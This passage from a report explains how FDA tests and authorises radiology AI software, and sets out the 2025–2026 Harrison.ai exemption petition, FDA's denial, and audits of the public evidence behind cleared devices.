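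The experts who set the reference standard disagree on some cases, so the maker has to decide in advance how to combine their opinions. Excluding those cases removes many of the hardest ones and raises the measured accuracy. FDA wants the accuracy estimates to reflect the disagreement. One method is to recalculate the results many times, each time with a different random selection of experts from the panel, and see how much the results vary. The same experts should not also serve as readers in the reader study, because their readings would be judged against a standard they helped set.

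### Fixing the threshold

The maker must also choose the score above which the software flags a case. FDA wants the algorithm, the scoring rules and the criteria for success settled before anyone runs the test. If a maker tested 100 diseased cases and set the threshold afterwards, it could pick a score that exactly 90 of them exceed and report 90% sensitivity. Because the threshold was chosen to produce that figure, it would predict little about how the software performs on new cases.

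A device can have a high AUC and still have a badly placed threshold. If a new type of scanner lowers every score by the same amount, diseased cases still score higher than healthy ones as often as before, so the AUC is unchanged. But fewer diseased cases reach the threshold, so sensitivity falls. The maker therefore needs to report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold customers will use. If customers can adjust it, FDA wants results for every setting or across the whole range.

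### Running the software alone

In a standalone test, the software processes every case with no clinician involved, and the maker compares its output with the reference standard. For software that gives one answer per scan, the comparison produces a two-by-two table like Scaida's.

Tests of CADe software also need a rule for deciding whether a mark is close enough to the tumour to count as a detection. Suppose a tumour fills a square 10 mm wide, and the software draws a square 20 mm wide with the same centre. Under one common rule, a mark is a hit if its centre lies inside the tumour, so this mark is a hit. Another rule is based on the area the two squares share divided by the total area they cover, which here is 100 mm² out of 400 mm², or 0.25. A maker that required at least 0.5 would count the same mark as a miss. FDA asks makers to choose the rule before the test and to show how accuracy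 changes as the rule becomes stricter.

Specificity is also a poor measure of false marks. A scan of a healthy lung with one wrong mark and a scan with six each count as one false alarm, though the radiologist has five more marks to dismiss in the second. FDA asks for the average number of false marks per case, separately for patients with and without the disease. Plotting sensitivity against this average at every threshold gives a free-response ROC (FROC) curve.

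For a 510(k), FDA would like the maker to test the predicate on the same cases as the new device. This is easy when the predicate is the maker's own earlier version, but often impossible when a competitor owns it. DeepHealth compared its 2025 version with the predicate and met its target of non-inferiority, meaning that the new version was not worse than the predicate by more than a margin set in advance. For CADe, FDA also wants to know how far the two products' marks overlap, because products with equal error rates can mark different tumours.

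### How many cases are enough

A sensitivity of 90% means little without the number of cases behind it. Several formulas give a 95% confidence interval. The Wilson interval, which reproduces Scaida's published figures, works well for proportions near 100%. If the software finds a share p of n diseased cases, the bounds are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Consider two products with the same sensitivity and a rule that the lower bound must exceed 80%.

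| Diseased cases found | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% | Yes |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% | No |

The second product may be just as good, but its maker has not collected enough evidence. A product tested on 50 diseased cases has to find 46 (92%) to pass. With 100 cases it has to find 88 (88%), and with 400 it has to find 336 (84%).

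Chance strongly affects results at these sample sizes. Software that truly finds 90% of cases would pass a 100-case test about 80% of the time and a 50-case test about 43% of the time. FDA expects the maker to justify its sample size statistically before the study. A maker that skips this step risks having a good product fail.

Some targets apply to the measured value rather than to the lower bound of its confidence interval. The maker of Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a mammography product that FDA cleared in April 2026, aimed for an AUC above 0.903 and measured 0.910 on 2,412 mammograms from 28 US facilities (Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT MMG (v1.1.10)* (2026)). The interval ran from 0.896 to 0.925, so its lower bound was below the target. MammoSightAI had a target of 0.95 and a measured AUC of 0.963, with an interval from 0.948 to 0.977. Both products would have narrowly failed a lower-bound rule like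 the one that Scaida's maker set itself.

The accuracy required for authorisation is partly a matter of custom. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software* gives an AUC of 0.95 as the established level for two triage product codes. But FDA cleared Scaida, a triage product, with an AUC of 0.926, so 0.95 does not seem to be a strict minimum for all triage software.

### What each CAD type has to show

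The tests differ because the products give the radiologist different information. FDA made the same point to Harrison.ai, saying that the methods for evaluating software that finds something differ from those for software that scores a finding the user has already defined.

| Type | Output | Main question in the test | Must readers improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADe (892.2070) | Marks on the image | Do the marks land on real abnormalities? | Yes |
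| CADx (892.2060) | Information about a lesion already found | Does it separate cancers from harmless lesions? | Yes |
| CADe/x (892.2090) | Marks and an assessment | Both of the above | Yes |
| CADt (892.2080) | An alert about a whole scan | Does it flag the right scans soon enough to help? | No |

The numbers in the table refer to sections of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, where FDA sets out the special controls for each type.

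For computer-assisted detection (CADe) software, FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) gives the maker some choice in how to show that readers improve, since the testing can include standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, "as applicable". Whether a mark is correct depends on the software's intended use. If the software is meant to find every lung nodule, a mark on a harmless one is correct, but if it is meant to find only nodules with certain features, a mark on any other nodule is an error.

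**CADx.** The software assesses lesions that have already been found, so scans without lesions are not useful for testing it. The test set must include both lesions that turned out to be cancer and lesions that looked suspicious but were harmless. If the harmless lesions are too easy to recognise, the test will overstate the software's accuracy. Using perfect outlines drawn by an expert will also overstate it if the score depends on how the user outlines the lesion and ordinary users do this less carefully. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires the maker to provide standalone results as well as the evidence on readers.

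**CADe/x** software helps to detect, localise and characterise a finding, Carey reports in *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*, and the maker has to test the whole sequence. Software that characterises very accurately the lesions it finds is of limited use if it overlooks a fifth of all lesions, and a test that scored only the lesions it found would not measure how many it missed.

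FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) gives the time until a clinician reviews an urgent image as one possible measure of effective triage. But RAPS reports that in practice, makers of this triage software (CADt) mainly run standalone tests that measure sensitivity, specificity, AUC and time to notification.

Time to notification only partly indicates how soon a radiologist will review a scan. Scaida's six-second analysis helps the patient only if somebody then acts on the alert. Suppose a radiologist has 40 minutes of unread scans and a new scan with a bleed joins the end of the queue. An alert could bring it forward by almost 40 minutes. If the queue were empty, the same alert would save no time. False alarms can also delay other patients, because each flagged scan can push an unflagged one back. FDA lists this among the risks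 of the category. A standalone test shows how often false alarms would occur but not how long the delays would be.

### Reader studies

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a set of cases with and without the software, and the maker compares their accuracy. FDA recommends a multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) design. In the fully crossed version, every reader interprets every case with and without the software, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

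The order of reading depends on how customers will use the product. Some CADe products are second readers, which show their marks only after the radiologist has finished. The study can copy this by having readers interpret each case unaided, then look again immediately with the marks visible. However, they may do better the second time simply because they get more time, and they may be careless the first time because they know they will see the marks. To reduce carelessness, FDA suggests withholding the marks for a random share of each reader's cases, and revealing which ones only after the unaided reading.

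Other products show their output from the start, and for these FDA suggests a crossover design. Each reader reads half the cases with the software and half without, waits at least four weeks to forget them, and then reads them all again with the conditions swapped. If readers perform better in one session than the other, both conditions benefit equally. However, using two separate sessions adds random variation to the comparison.

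Readers' accuracy in either design may differ from their accuracy at work. They know that no patient depends on their answer, and if half the cases are diseased, they may notice and call more of them positive. These distortions affect both conditions, so the difference in accuracy between the conditions is more reliable than either accuracy figure alone.

**Why readers and cases are both random.** FDA asks for confidence intervals that account for variation between readers as well as between cases. A maker with 16 radiologists wants to draw a conclusion about thousands of others who were not in the study, and about future patients. So the analysis treats both as samples. In simplified form, the variance of the average gain is

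σ²(readers)/R + σ²(cases)/C + σ²(both)/(R × C),

where R is the number of readers and C the number of cases. The first term reflects how much the benefit differs from one reader to another, the second how much it differs between cases, and the third how much particular readers differ on particular cases.

Adding cases does not shrink the first term. Suppose the true benefit varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 0.04 in AUC. With four readers, this variation alone gives the average benefit a margin of error of at least 0.04 in either direction, even with a million cases. An average gain of 0.03 would then be compatible with no gain. With 16 readers, the margin falls to about 0.02, and the same gain would be convincing if there were enough cases. If the analysis treated the four readers as fixed, the gain could be statistically significant, but the result would apply only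 to those four people.

The formula can't correct for badly chosen readers. If software helps general radiologists more than breast specialists, a maker can raise the average gain by recruiting generalists, but the result won't apply to a specialist clinic. FDA warns against small groups with similar training, such as readers who all work in one clinic. FDA lets makers skip a new reader study in some cases, most often when they update their own product. On the same cases, the new version must have either higher sensitivity or fewer false marks than the old one without getting worse on the other measure, or it must have a better FROC curve. Its marks must also be reasonably consistent with the old version's. DeepHealth's 2025 submission relied on an earlier reader study in this way.

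### A reader study in numbers

SMART-B, made by See-Mode, analyses breast ultrasound images. Its reader study used one case from each of 589 patients and 16 US board-certified radiologists, according to Innolitics' *See-Mode Augmented Reporting Tool, Breast (SMART-B)*. With the software, the radiologists' average AUC rose by 0.073 (p = 0.001). See-Mode also tested the software alone on images from 972 patients at 11 institutions, and it located lesions correctly 98.6% of the time.

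The AUC in this study came from a localisation ROC curve, where a reader gets credit for a diseased case only if they also mark the lesion in the right place. The overlap between the mark and the true lesion had to be more than half of their combined area. Like an ordinary AUC, this one compares random pairs of one diseased and one healthy case, so a gain of 0.073 means that the average reader got about seven more pairs right out of every 100 with the software.

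A reader's AUC can improve without any change in her decisions, so the increase in AUC does not mean that readers found 7% more cancers. For example, a reader who raises her suspicion of a tumour from 80 to 95 out of 100 may improve her AUC, though she would have sent the patient for a biopsy either way. FDA therefore recommends sensitivity and specificity as secondary measures, based on an explicit decision such as whether to recall the patient.

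MammoScreen 3, which FDA cleared in 2024, has such results. In a study of 240 mammograms, the average AUC rose by 0.074 (interval 0.047 to 0.101) (Innolitics' *MammoScreen® (3)* (2024)). That is almost the same gain as SMART-B's. Sensitivity rose by 8.6 percentage points (4.0 to 13.3) and specificity by 2.1 points (0.6 to 3.6). The average reader caught about nine more cancers for every 100 women with cancer in the test, and raised about two fewer false alarms for every 100 without it. Improvement in both matters because simply calling more cases positive would have raised only sensitivity.

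### Checking subgroups

Software can perform well on average but fail badly on some groups of cases. Suppose it finds 88 of 90 diseased cases on one brand of scanner but only 2 of 10 on another. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, so it passes the test in the table above, but it would miss most diseased cases at a hospital that uses the second brand.

The special controls for CADe, CADx and triage software require enough cases to estimate accuracy in each important group. None of them lists age, sex or ethnicity as an example of such a group. In its CADe guidance, however, FDA asks for patients' age, sex and ethnicity when available, and for a test set that includes diverse demographic groups. DeepHealth reported consistent results across breast density, age, race and ethnicity, and lesion type.

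Makers sometimes test separately whether their software stays accurate on images from different scanners. One mammography software maker wanted to support Siemens equipment as well as other brands, so it ran the software on 2,425 cases, mainly to test whether the AUC on Siemens images was non-inferior to the AUC on the rest (Innolitics). Where a full study is impractical, FDA may accept laboratory measurements, simulated images, or a technical argument that two scanners work in the same way. It warns makers not to expose patients to extra radiation just to compare scanners.

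Accuracy figures for most subgroups are much less certain than the overall figure. A maker needs enough cases to reach statistical significance in a subgroup only if it wants to make a specific claim about that group. If the software finds 9 of 10 diseased cases among patients over 80, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from 60% to 98%, so the software could be excellent in this group or could miss two cases in five. A maker can truthfully report that it found no significant difference between groups even if the groups were too small to reveal one.

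Subgroups also overlap. If most of the older patients in a test came from one hospital with an old scanner, low sensitivity among them could be due to their age, the scanner or the hospital's way of working. Separate tables for age, scanner and site would each show a drop without identifying the cause. The maker would need to test the device on older patients from other sites to find out.

Even a large, balanced test covers only some conditions. Delfino and colleagues note that results may hold only for the scanner settings, software versions, technologists and patient information in the test. The FDA therefore recommends that makers identify the equipment and imaging techniques used in testing.

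## Why an authorisation covers one disease and one type of image

A radiologist checks a chest X-ray for anything that might be wrong, but AI software is usually authorised to look for only one finding or a short list. A hospital that also wants help with chest CT normally has to buy another product. There are legal and scientific reasons for this. The Australian company Harrison.ai challenged both in October 2025, when it asked FDA to let experienced makers launch some new products without a review.

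### The legal limit

According to FDA's guidance for its staff, a 510(k) device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and the law generally requires reviewers to determine the new device's intended use from its proposed label.

Suppose mlHealth 360 wants Scaida to flag blood clots in the lungs on chest CT as well as bleeds in the head. The intended use stays the same, so another triage product can serve as the predicate. But the indications change, and the 294 head scans provide no evidence of how well Scaida detects clots in the lungs. The company has to collect chest scans, have experts decide which ones show a clot, repeat the test and normally file a new 510(k).

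If the company instead wants Scaida to name the kind of bleed, the intended use changes to diagnosis. It then needs a diagnostic product as its predicate or, if there is none, a De Novo grant.

A maker cannot avoid these limits by using a vague label. It might win clearance for software that analyses chest images in general and later add that the software finds lung nodules. Since 1998, FDA has had guidance on when adding a specific indication to a general one changes the intended use and so requires premarket approval (PMA). The agency judges each case against a set of criteria.

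The 510(k) test does not restrict a submission to one disease, though. Harrison.ai has nine clearances that cover 13 indications. In September 2026, DeepHealth received a single clearance for software, built on a foundation model, that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

Evidence is expensive to collect, which gives makers a reason to seek authorisation for fewer findings. If a device had an 80% chance of passing the test for each of ten findings, and the results were independent, it would pass all ten about 11% of the time. The maker could collect more cases for every finding, or drop the findings that failed and apply for authorisation for the rest.

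### Why accuracy does not carry over

**The reference standard changes.** A company that has tested mammography software knows how to collect biopsy results and a year or more of follow-up scans. That experience only modestly prepares it to test software that detects bleeding in the brain. There is usually no tissue to examine, so the company would have to recruit neuroradiologists and decide what to do when they disagree.

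Each type of medical image is made differently. A chest X-ray is a flat picture in which the ribs, heart and lungs overlap. A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles and computes cross-sections from them. MRI uses no X-rays and records radio signals from hydrogen in the body. The Radiological Society of North America, in its comments on the petition (RSNA, 2026), points out that each type relies on different physics and mathematics and has its own artefacts. Metal, for example, produces bright and dark streaks on CT but distorts or blanks out part of an MRI image. Software that has learned to ignore the artefacts in one type of image may still mistake those in another for disease.

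**The patients change.** Scaida's alerts would be right less often in a queue with fewer bleeds, and the same holds for any such software. The share of alarms that are right, the positive predictive value, is

sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Take software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and run it on 1,000 patients.

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
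|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 8% |

At 10% prevalence, a doctor who follows up an alarm finds disease half the time. At 1%, she finds it about one time in 12 and may soon stop taking the alarms seriously. For half the alarms to be correct at 1% prevalence, the software would need a specificity of about 99.1% with the same sensitivity.

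Sensitivity may also change from one group of patients to another. Patients who come to an emergency department with symptoms tend to have larger or more advanced disease than people at a screening clinic, which makes the disease easier to see. A maker that tested its software only on emergency patients would probably overstate the share of cases it would find at a screening clinic.

**The relative harm of a missed case and a false alarm depends on the disease.** If missing a case does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, flagging a scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease is above 1%. If a miss does only nine times as much harm, flagging is worthwhile above 10%. A maker with equally good algorithms for two such diseases should therefore set different thresholds, and customers will get different sensitivity and specificity from each.

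These reasons are strongest when the tasks are very different, as in RSNA's examples of mammography, lung nodules and the follow-up of brain cancer. Two findings on the same chest X-ray share the scanner, the physics and most of the patients, and one panel of experts may be able to judge both. The findings can still differ in prevalence and in how much harm a missed case causes, so each needs its own accuracy figures, but the maker could get both from one set of scans.

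### What Harrison.ai asked for

The consultancy Rubrum Advising filed the petition for Harrison.ai. The petition covered the four CAD types (CADe, CADx, CADe/x and CADt). In its announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the company said the affected product codes account for about 15% of the clearances on FDA's AI list.

A maker with one cleared triage product could have launched other triage products without a 510(k), and a maker with one clearance in any of the other three categories could have launched products in all three without one. For example, the CADe category includes software that marks tooth decay on dental X-rays. A maker with clearance for that software could have sold software that scores breast lesions on MRI for suspicion of cancer, without the FDA first reviewing the breast software's accuracy.

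In return, new special controls would have required makers to monitor performance after release, make results exportable, put the instructions inside the user interface, and sell only to sites with a training programme for that device. The main users would have had to be people qualified to read the images unaided. The products would have stayed in class II, with the existing special controls, and FDA could still have inspected the makers.

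In *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, Carey reports that Harrison.ai first argued there was an "innovation gap", in which makers often cut their products down for the US market and seek clearance for a few narrow tasks, while customers in Europe get the full version. The company also argued that one CAD clearance was a fair qualification for another, because the special controls for CADe, CADx and CADe/x have the same key elements. And it pointed out that FDA had already used its power to grant partial exemptions in 2018.

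Harrison.ai also wanted makers to have more freedom over testing. For example, they could run studies of many findings at once, which the company considered closer to clinical practice, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

### The test for an exemption

Congress lets FDA exempt a class II device from the 510(k) requirement if a 510(k) is not necessary to assure the device's safety and effectiveness. FDA has to answer a petition for exemption within 180 days, or the law treats the petition as granted. The agency's notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, lists four factors it generally considers, which come from FDA's 1998 notice and guidance.

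1. The device has no significant history of false or misleading claims, or of risks from its inherent characteristics.
2. The characteristics it needs to perform safely and effectively are well established.
3. Users can readily detect changes that could affect safety and effectiveness, by looking or by routine testing, before harm occurs. Alternatively, the changes would not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.
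4. Changes to the device would be unlikely to put it in a different class.

The third factor is the hard one for diagnostic software. A user can see that a surgical clamp no longer closes, but when software leaves a scan unmarked, a radiologist can't tell from the output alone whether the lung is healthy or the software has missed a tumour.

### What the radiologists' societies said

The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, recommended changes for FDA to make if it granted the petition, without saying whether it should. Many of the recommendations would have tied the exemption more closely to a maker's experience. A maker would need a clearance for the same type of CAD product. Experience with flat chest X-rays would not count towards three-dimensional chest CT, but experience with chest CT could count towards CT of the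 abdomen and pelvis. A clearance for a conventional single-task network would not qualify a maker to sell a product built on a general foundation model, unless the new product did a similar narrow task.

The college worried that a company could file an easy 510(k) only to get the qualifying clearance, then use it to launch a much harder product. Exempt makers would also choose their own product codes, so a company could put a product in the wrong category by mistake or on purpose.

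The college was also concerned that exempt products would no longer come with the public 510(k) summaries, which it says are the main public source on how a device performs. Hospitals would have to do more checking, for which they receive no dedicated payment, and small practices may not be able to do it. To compensate, the college wanted sites to join an independent national registry that compares performance across hospitals. It runs such a registry and named it as an example, so it had an interest in the recommendation, but there is a real need for an outside check.

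RSNA opposed the petition. It argued mainly that a maker's record shows engineering ability, whereas FDA's review is meant to establish whether the product works on patients. It warned that AI can miss findings or delay diagnoses without visibly malfunctioning. It also said that monitoring after release is still underdeveloped, so removing the 510(k) would leave almost no systematic independent check.

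The makers were split over the petition. Lunit supported it, arguing that repeating the 510(k) for every minor update or new type of lesion gives diminishing returns. But a new type of lesion can change the disease, the patients and the reference standard, while a minor update can leave all three as they were. Quibim, another supporter, blamed the current route for a market of single-finding products. RevealDx, which had just won a clearance, asked FDA to reject the petition entirely, as did the Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems, also strongly opposed it.

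### Why FDA said no

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before it would have taken effect by default. Carey gives the fullest account of the 16-page letter.

In a 510(k) decision, FDA compares one device with one predicate. It does not certify the maker's development process, and it noted that the maker may not have experience with the process used to develop its own cleared device. Presumably this could happen when a company has bought a product or hired a contractor to build it. A maker would also be free to use a different process for its next device.

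FDA then argued that skill in one indication may not transfer to another. For a new indication, a maker has to understand the clinical workflow and its risks, gather a representative set of cases of the right size, and choose a suitable reference standard. As evidence, FDA said it had put on hold every 510(k) submission it later cleared under one CAD code, including those from experienced makers.

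It also rejected the idea that clearance for one of CADe, CADx or CADe/x should count for the others, because marking a finding and scoring a finding need different tests. The special controls use similar wording for all three, as Harrison.ai said. But "reference standard" can mean a biopsy for one product and three experts' opinions for another, so the wording is poor evidence that the testing is similar.

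On the third exemption factor, Harrison.ai claimed that radiologists can readily detect changes in CAD software by looking at the images or through routine testing. FDA answered that, for an individual patient, a wrong output may lead to a misdiagnosis before anyone knows whether the reader, the software and the true diagnosis agree.

FDA's remaining objection was to the post-market plan. Each maker would have assessed its own device's risk and decided what monitoring was proportionate, and the petition gave FDA no way to evaluate the individual plans. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that the agency cited the limitations of post-market monitoring in general.

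FDA argued that the exemption from 510(k) review would be against the public interest and that the agency could not legally grant it (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). The law allows an exemption only where a 510(k) is unnecessary, so once FDA had concluded that these reviews were necessary, it had little room to waive them in exchange for other safeguards. It suggested that makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), in which FDA authorises a list of future changes in advance, and that they discuss their plans with the agency before filing.

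### Harrison.ai's reply, and which arguments hold

Harrison.ai answered in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that PCCPs do not solve the problem, because the evidence FDA demands is poorly suited to software that looks for many things at once. It also interpreted the figure on holds differently, arguing that if every submission runs into trouble, including those from experienced makers, the requirements may be at fault.

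The figure alone doesn't show whether a hold reflects a badly designed study or an unreasonable request. It would help to know how often the extra work changed a product's measured accuracy or its label. But even on Harrison.ai's reading, the figure undercuts the original petition. If experienced makers and FDA regularly disagree about what counts as a sound test, a clearance is weak evidence that the maker's next test will meet the same standard if nobody checks it. The natural remedy would be to change the standard and keep the review.

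That is roughly what the company now proposes. It endorses three suggestions from the public comments:

- Accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence, in place of reader studies.
- Accept more data from outside the United States.
- Count time saved by clinicians as a benefit in its own right.

The case for accepting foreign data is good where a maker can show that the patients, scanners and clinical practice are similar to those in the US, which FDA already asks for. The proposal on reader studies is more doubtful. Harrison.ai argues that clinicians routinely verify the software's output, but makers use reader studies to find out whether they do. A test of the software alone cannot show whether radiologists accept false marks too easily or look less carefully where there is no mark. The American College of Radiology's position on the proposal was more permissive than FDA's current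 rules, provided that every main user could read the images independently. Training may reduce over-reliance on the software, but it probably does not remove it.

FDA's case against the petition as written is stronger than the case for it. The petition would have let a maker move from detecting tooth decay to detecting breast cancer, and monitoring afterwards can't help the patients whose cancers the software misses first. FDA's reasons are weaker against a narrower version. In the college's example, a maker moves from chest CT to abdominal CT. The type of image and much of the method stay the same, which somewhat weakens most of FDA's objections about transferable skill. Errors would still be hard to see, because a missed liver tumour is no more obvious to the user than a missed lung tumour.

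Harrison.ai also wrote that the 48 commenters broadly agreed that the gap between the US and other countries is real and harms patients. RSNA acknowledged legitimate challenges, but most commenters opposed the petition, and the Coalition for Health AI told FDA that the current framework was working. A longer list of findings abroad also doesn't prove that patients there are healthier, which would require comparing what happened to patients with and without the extra findings.

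### What the limits bind in practice

An authorisation restricts what a company may claim much more than what a doctor may do. RadLogics had clearance for its AlphaPoint software to be used for the review, analysis and interchange of chest CT images. AuntMinnie's *FDA hits RadLogics with warning letter* reports that FDA, citing wording on the company's website, found RadLogics promoting AlphaPoint as software that detects abnormalities. The agency called the product adulterated and misbranded because RadLogics had no premarket approval (PMA) to support such claims.

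Clinicians remain free to use a device outside its labelled indications, a practice called off-label use, as BioWorld noted in 2022. A radiologist could run software on a type of patient its maker never tested it on, restrained mainly by professional judgement, hospital policy and the risk of a lawsuit.

In April 2022 FDA wrote to health care providers about stroke triage software that flags suspected blockages of large brain arteries, because information from real-world use suggested that some providers might not know what the software was for. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), warned that doctors should never use the software in place of a specialist's reading, and that a scan without an alert may still show a blockage.

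Suppose the software finds 90 of 100 blockages. When doctors use it as intended, an imaging physician still reads the other ten scans in the normal order, so those patients get the same care they would have had without the software. If a stroke team treats the lack of an alert as an all-clear, the same ten patients may lose critical time, even though the software's error rate hasn't changed. The moderate risk class of triage software depends on a physician still reading every scan, and off-label use can remove that step.

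The letter also warned that a product may cover only some of the brain's arteries, so a doctor who doesn't know which ones could take the lack of an alert as reassurance about an artery the software wasn't designed to check.

The FDA only reminded providers of the intended use, worked with makers to spread the message and encouraged reports of harm. Its letter gave no figures for misuse or injury, so it suggests that the problem was serious enough to warrant a warning but doesn't show how common it was. In July 2023 the agency added a newly published study of how the software performs in practice and left its advice unchanged.

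Labels can encourage misuse. The American College of Radiology complains that some describe the user too vaguely to distinguish a trained imaging physician from other staff who merely receive the output. Harrison.ai's petition addressed this problem by proposing to require training and qualified users. That may have been the most useful part of the proposal, and the college wanted the requirement for radiology CAD devices in general, whatever FDA decided about the exemption.

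The line between a maker's product and a doctor's practice is now disputed for newer software. In August 2026 Mosaic Clinical Technologies, part of the radiology company Radiology Partners, petitioned FDA about vision language models, which take in images and text and produce text. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*, Mosaic argues that a model designed, trained and marketed for diagnostic imaging is a medical device even if the buyer adjusts it further before clinical use. Otherwise, a company could sell an almost finished diagnostic product and leave the last step and the regulatory responsibility to the hospital.

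### What narrow scope costs

Hospitals that want broad coverage have to combine many products. Each one needs a contract, a connection to the hospital's image system, staff training and some form of checking. US providers receive no dedicated payment for the checking. Quibim complained to the FDA that American clinicians often get tools for isolated tasks, although reading a scan involves many findings and several organs.

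Some diseases may never get a product. If a finding appears on one chest X-ray in 1,000, a maker needs to search about 100,000 X-rays to collect 100 positive cases. That search costs about the same whether or not the finding is commercially valuable, so companies have good reason to compete over common emergencies such as strokes and brain bleeds and leave rarer conditions alone. Testing for many findings on one large set of scans would spread the cost, though each finding would still need enough positive cases.

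The US version of a product can cover far fewer findings than the version sold abroad. Harrison.ai's US clearances cover 13 indications across chest X-ray and brain CT, while the company says radiologists elsewhere can use chest X-ray software that evaluates more than 100 findings at once. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, and an indication on an FDA label may not correspond exactly to one "finding" in a brochure. But the radiologist Keith Dreyer showed FDA's advisory committee a similar gap across several types of imaging in November 2024.

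Harrison.ai links this to the US shortage of radiologists, which it says could reach 42,000 by 2033. It estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. A wider range of products might help, especially in rural hospitals where nobody reads an X-ray taken at night until much later. But radiologists save time only if the extra alarms are mostly right, which for rare findings requires very high specificity.

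FDA could fairly easily measure how often makers remove a finding or narrow an indication during review to satisfy the agency. It tracks applications that makers withdraw and those it refuses, but according to Harrison.ai it does not systematically track these cuts. Some cuts protect patients from software that did not work, while others may remove a useful function because the maker could not afford another study. Without a record of what makers dropped and why, nobody can tell how many there are of each.

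## What the public evidence behind authorised devices shows

Hospitals can read the short summary that FDA publishes after authorising a device, and any studies that the maker or outside researchers have put in a journal or trial registry, but not the full file that the maker sends to FDA. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups reviewed these public sources to find out how makers had tested their devices, on whom, and whether anyone had measured the effect on patients' health.

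### How many devices have a clinical study

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) searched the documents on FDA's website for clinical performance studies of all 903 devices on the agency's AI list at the end of August 2024. They found studies for 505 devices (56%). For another 218 (24%), the maker stated that it had done none. For the remaining 180, the documents did not make clear whether the maker had done one.

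"Clinical study" is used broadly here and includes tests on stored scans such as Scaida's. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning they used data hospitals had already collected. Only 41 were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised. The public documents did not give the design of the other 259, just over half of the total.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) covered an earlier set, the 691 devices authorised up to July 2023. They could not find a study design for 323 of them (47%). Where a summary gave the sample size, the median was 300 and the range was 5 to 374,160. They also searched two literature databases for device and maker names, and found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 272 devices (39%).

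The record for bone and joint surgery is a little better. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Lee, Jay and colleagues, 2026) sorts 70 devices by their most demanding test. Sixteen (23%) had only bench tests of the software, 48 (69%) had a test on existing patient data, and six (9%) had a formal prospective trial. The average share of newly cleared devices with no clinical testing fell from 62% in 2017 to 2019 to less than 20% in 2022 to 2024. The studies remain small, with a median of 208 participants.

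Lunde's review collected trial registration numbers from FDA's summary pages for 1,357 devices, looked up each trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, and searched for related papers. It linked only 34 devices to a registered trial, and only 12 of those to a peer-reviewed publication. In 28 of the 34 trials, the primary endpoint, the result the trial was mainly designed to measure, was accuracy or another stand-in for health outcomes. In three it was a process measure such as workflow efficiency, and in the other three it was an outcome that matters directly to patients, a category that included survival, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to function.

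| Audit | Devices | Any clinical study | Prospective or randomised | Randomised | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 56% | 5.9% | 1.3% | – |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 53% (gave a design) | 7.7% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | 70 | 77% | 8.6% | – | – |
| Lunde | 1,357 | – | 2.2% (registered) | – | 0.2% |

The percentages are shares of all devices in each audit, and a dash means that the audit gave no comparable figure.

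Some of the differences between the rows come from the search methods. Lin and colleagues found papers on 272 devices, while Lunde found papers on only 12. This is mainly because Lunde counted a paper only if it belonged to a registered trial, and manufacturers often do not register tests on stored scans.

Lunde's figure of three devices is probably too low as well. A trial that began after authorisation will not be in the FDA's summary. The separate search for published outcome studies used terms such as "mortality" and "readmission", so it could easily miss a paper on cancers overlooked at screening. A trial that measured survival as a secondary endpoint did not count. But even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be about 2% of devices.

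### Who was in the tests

To judge whether a product will work on its own patients, a hospital needs to know who the test patients were. Lin and colleagues found demographic details for only 31 of 691 devices (4.5%). Newer summaries include them more often. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries of 168 devices authorised in 2024. Of these, 43.5% gave the patients' sex and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. An earlier review of devices from 1995 to 2023 had found race or ethnicity in 3.6%.

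Showing that software works equally well for all patients is harder than describing them, and only 60 of the 691 devices in Lin's audit came with separate results for any subgroup, most often men and women. That share also rose, from 2.5% of devices before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards. Even overall accuracy is often missing. Almarie and colleagues found both sensitivity and specificity in only 29% of the 2024 summaries. Some of these omissions are harmless, because neither measure suits software that sharpens an image or outlines an organ.

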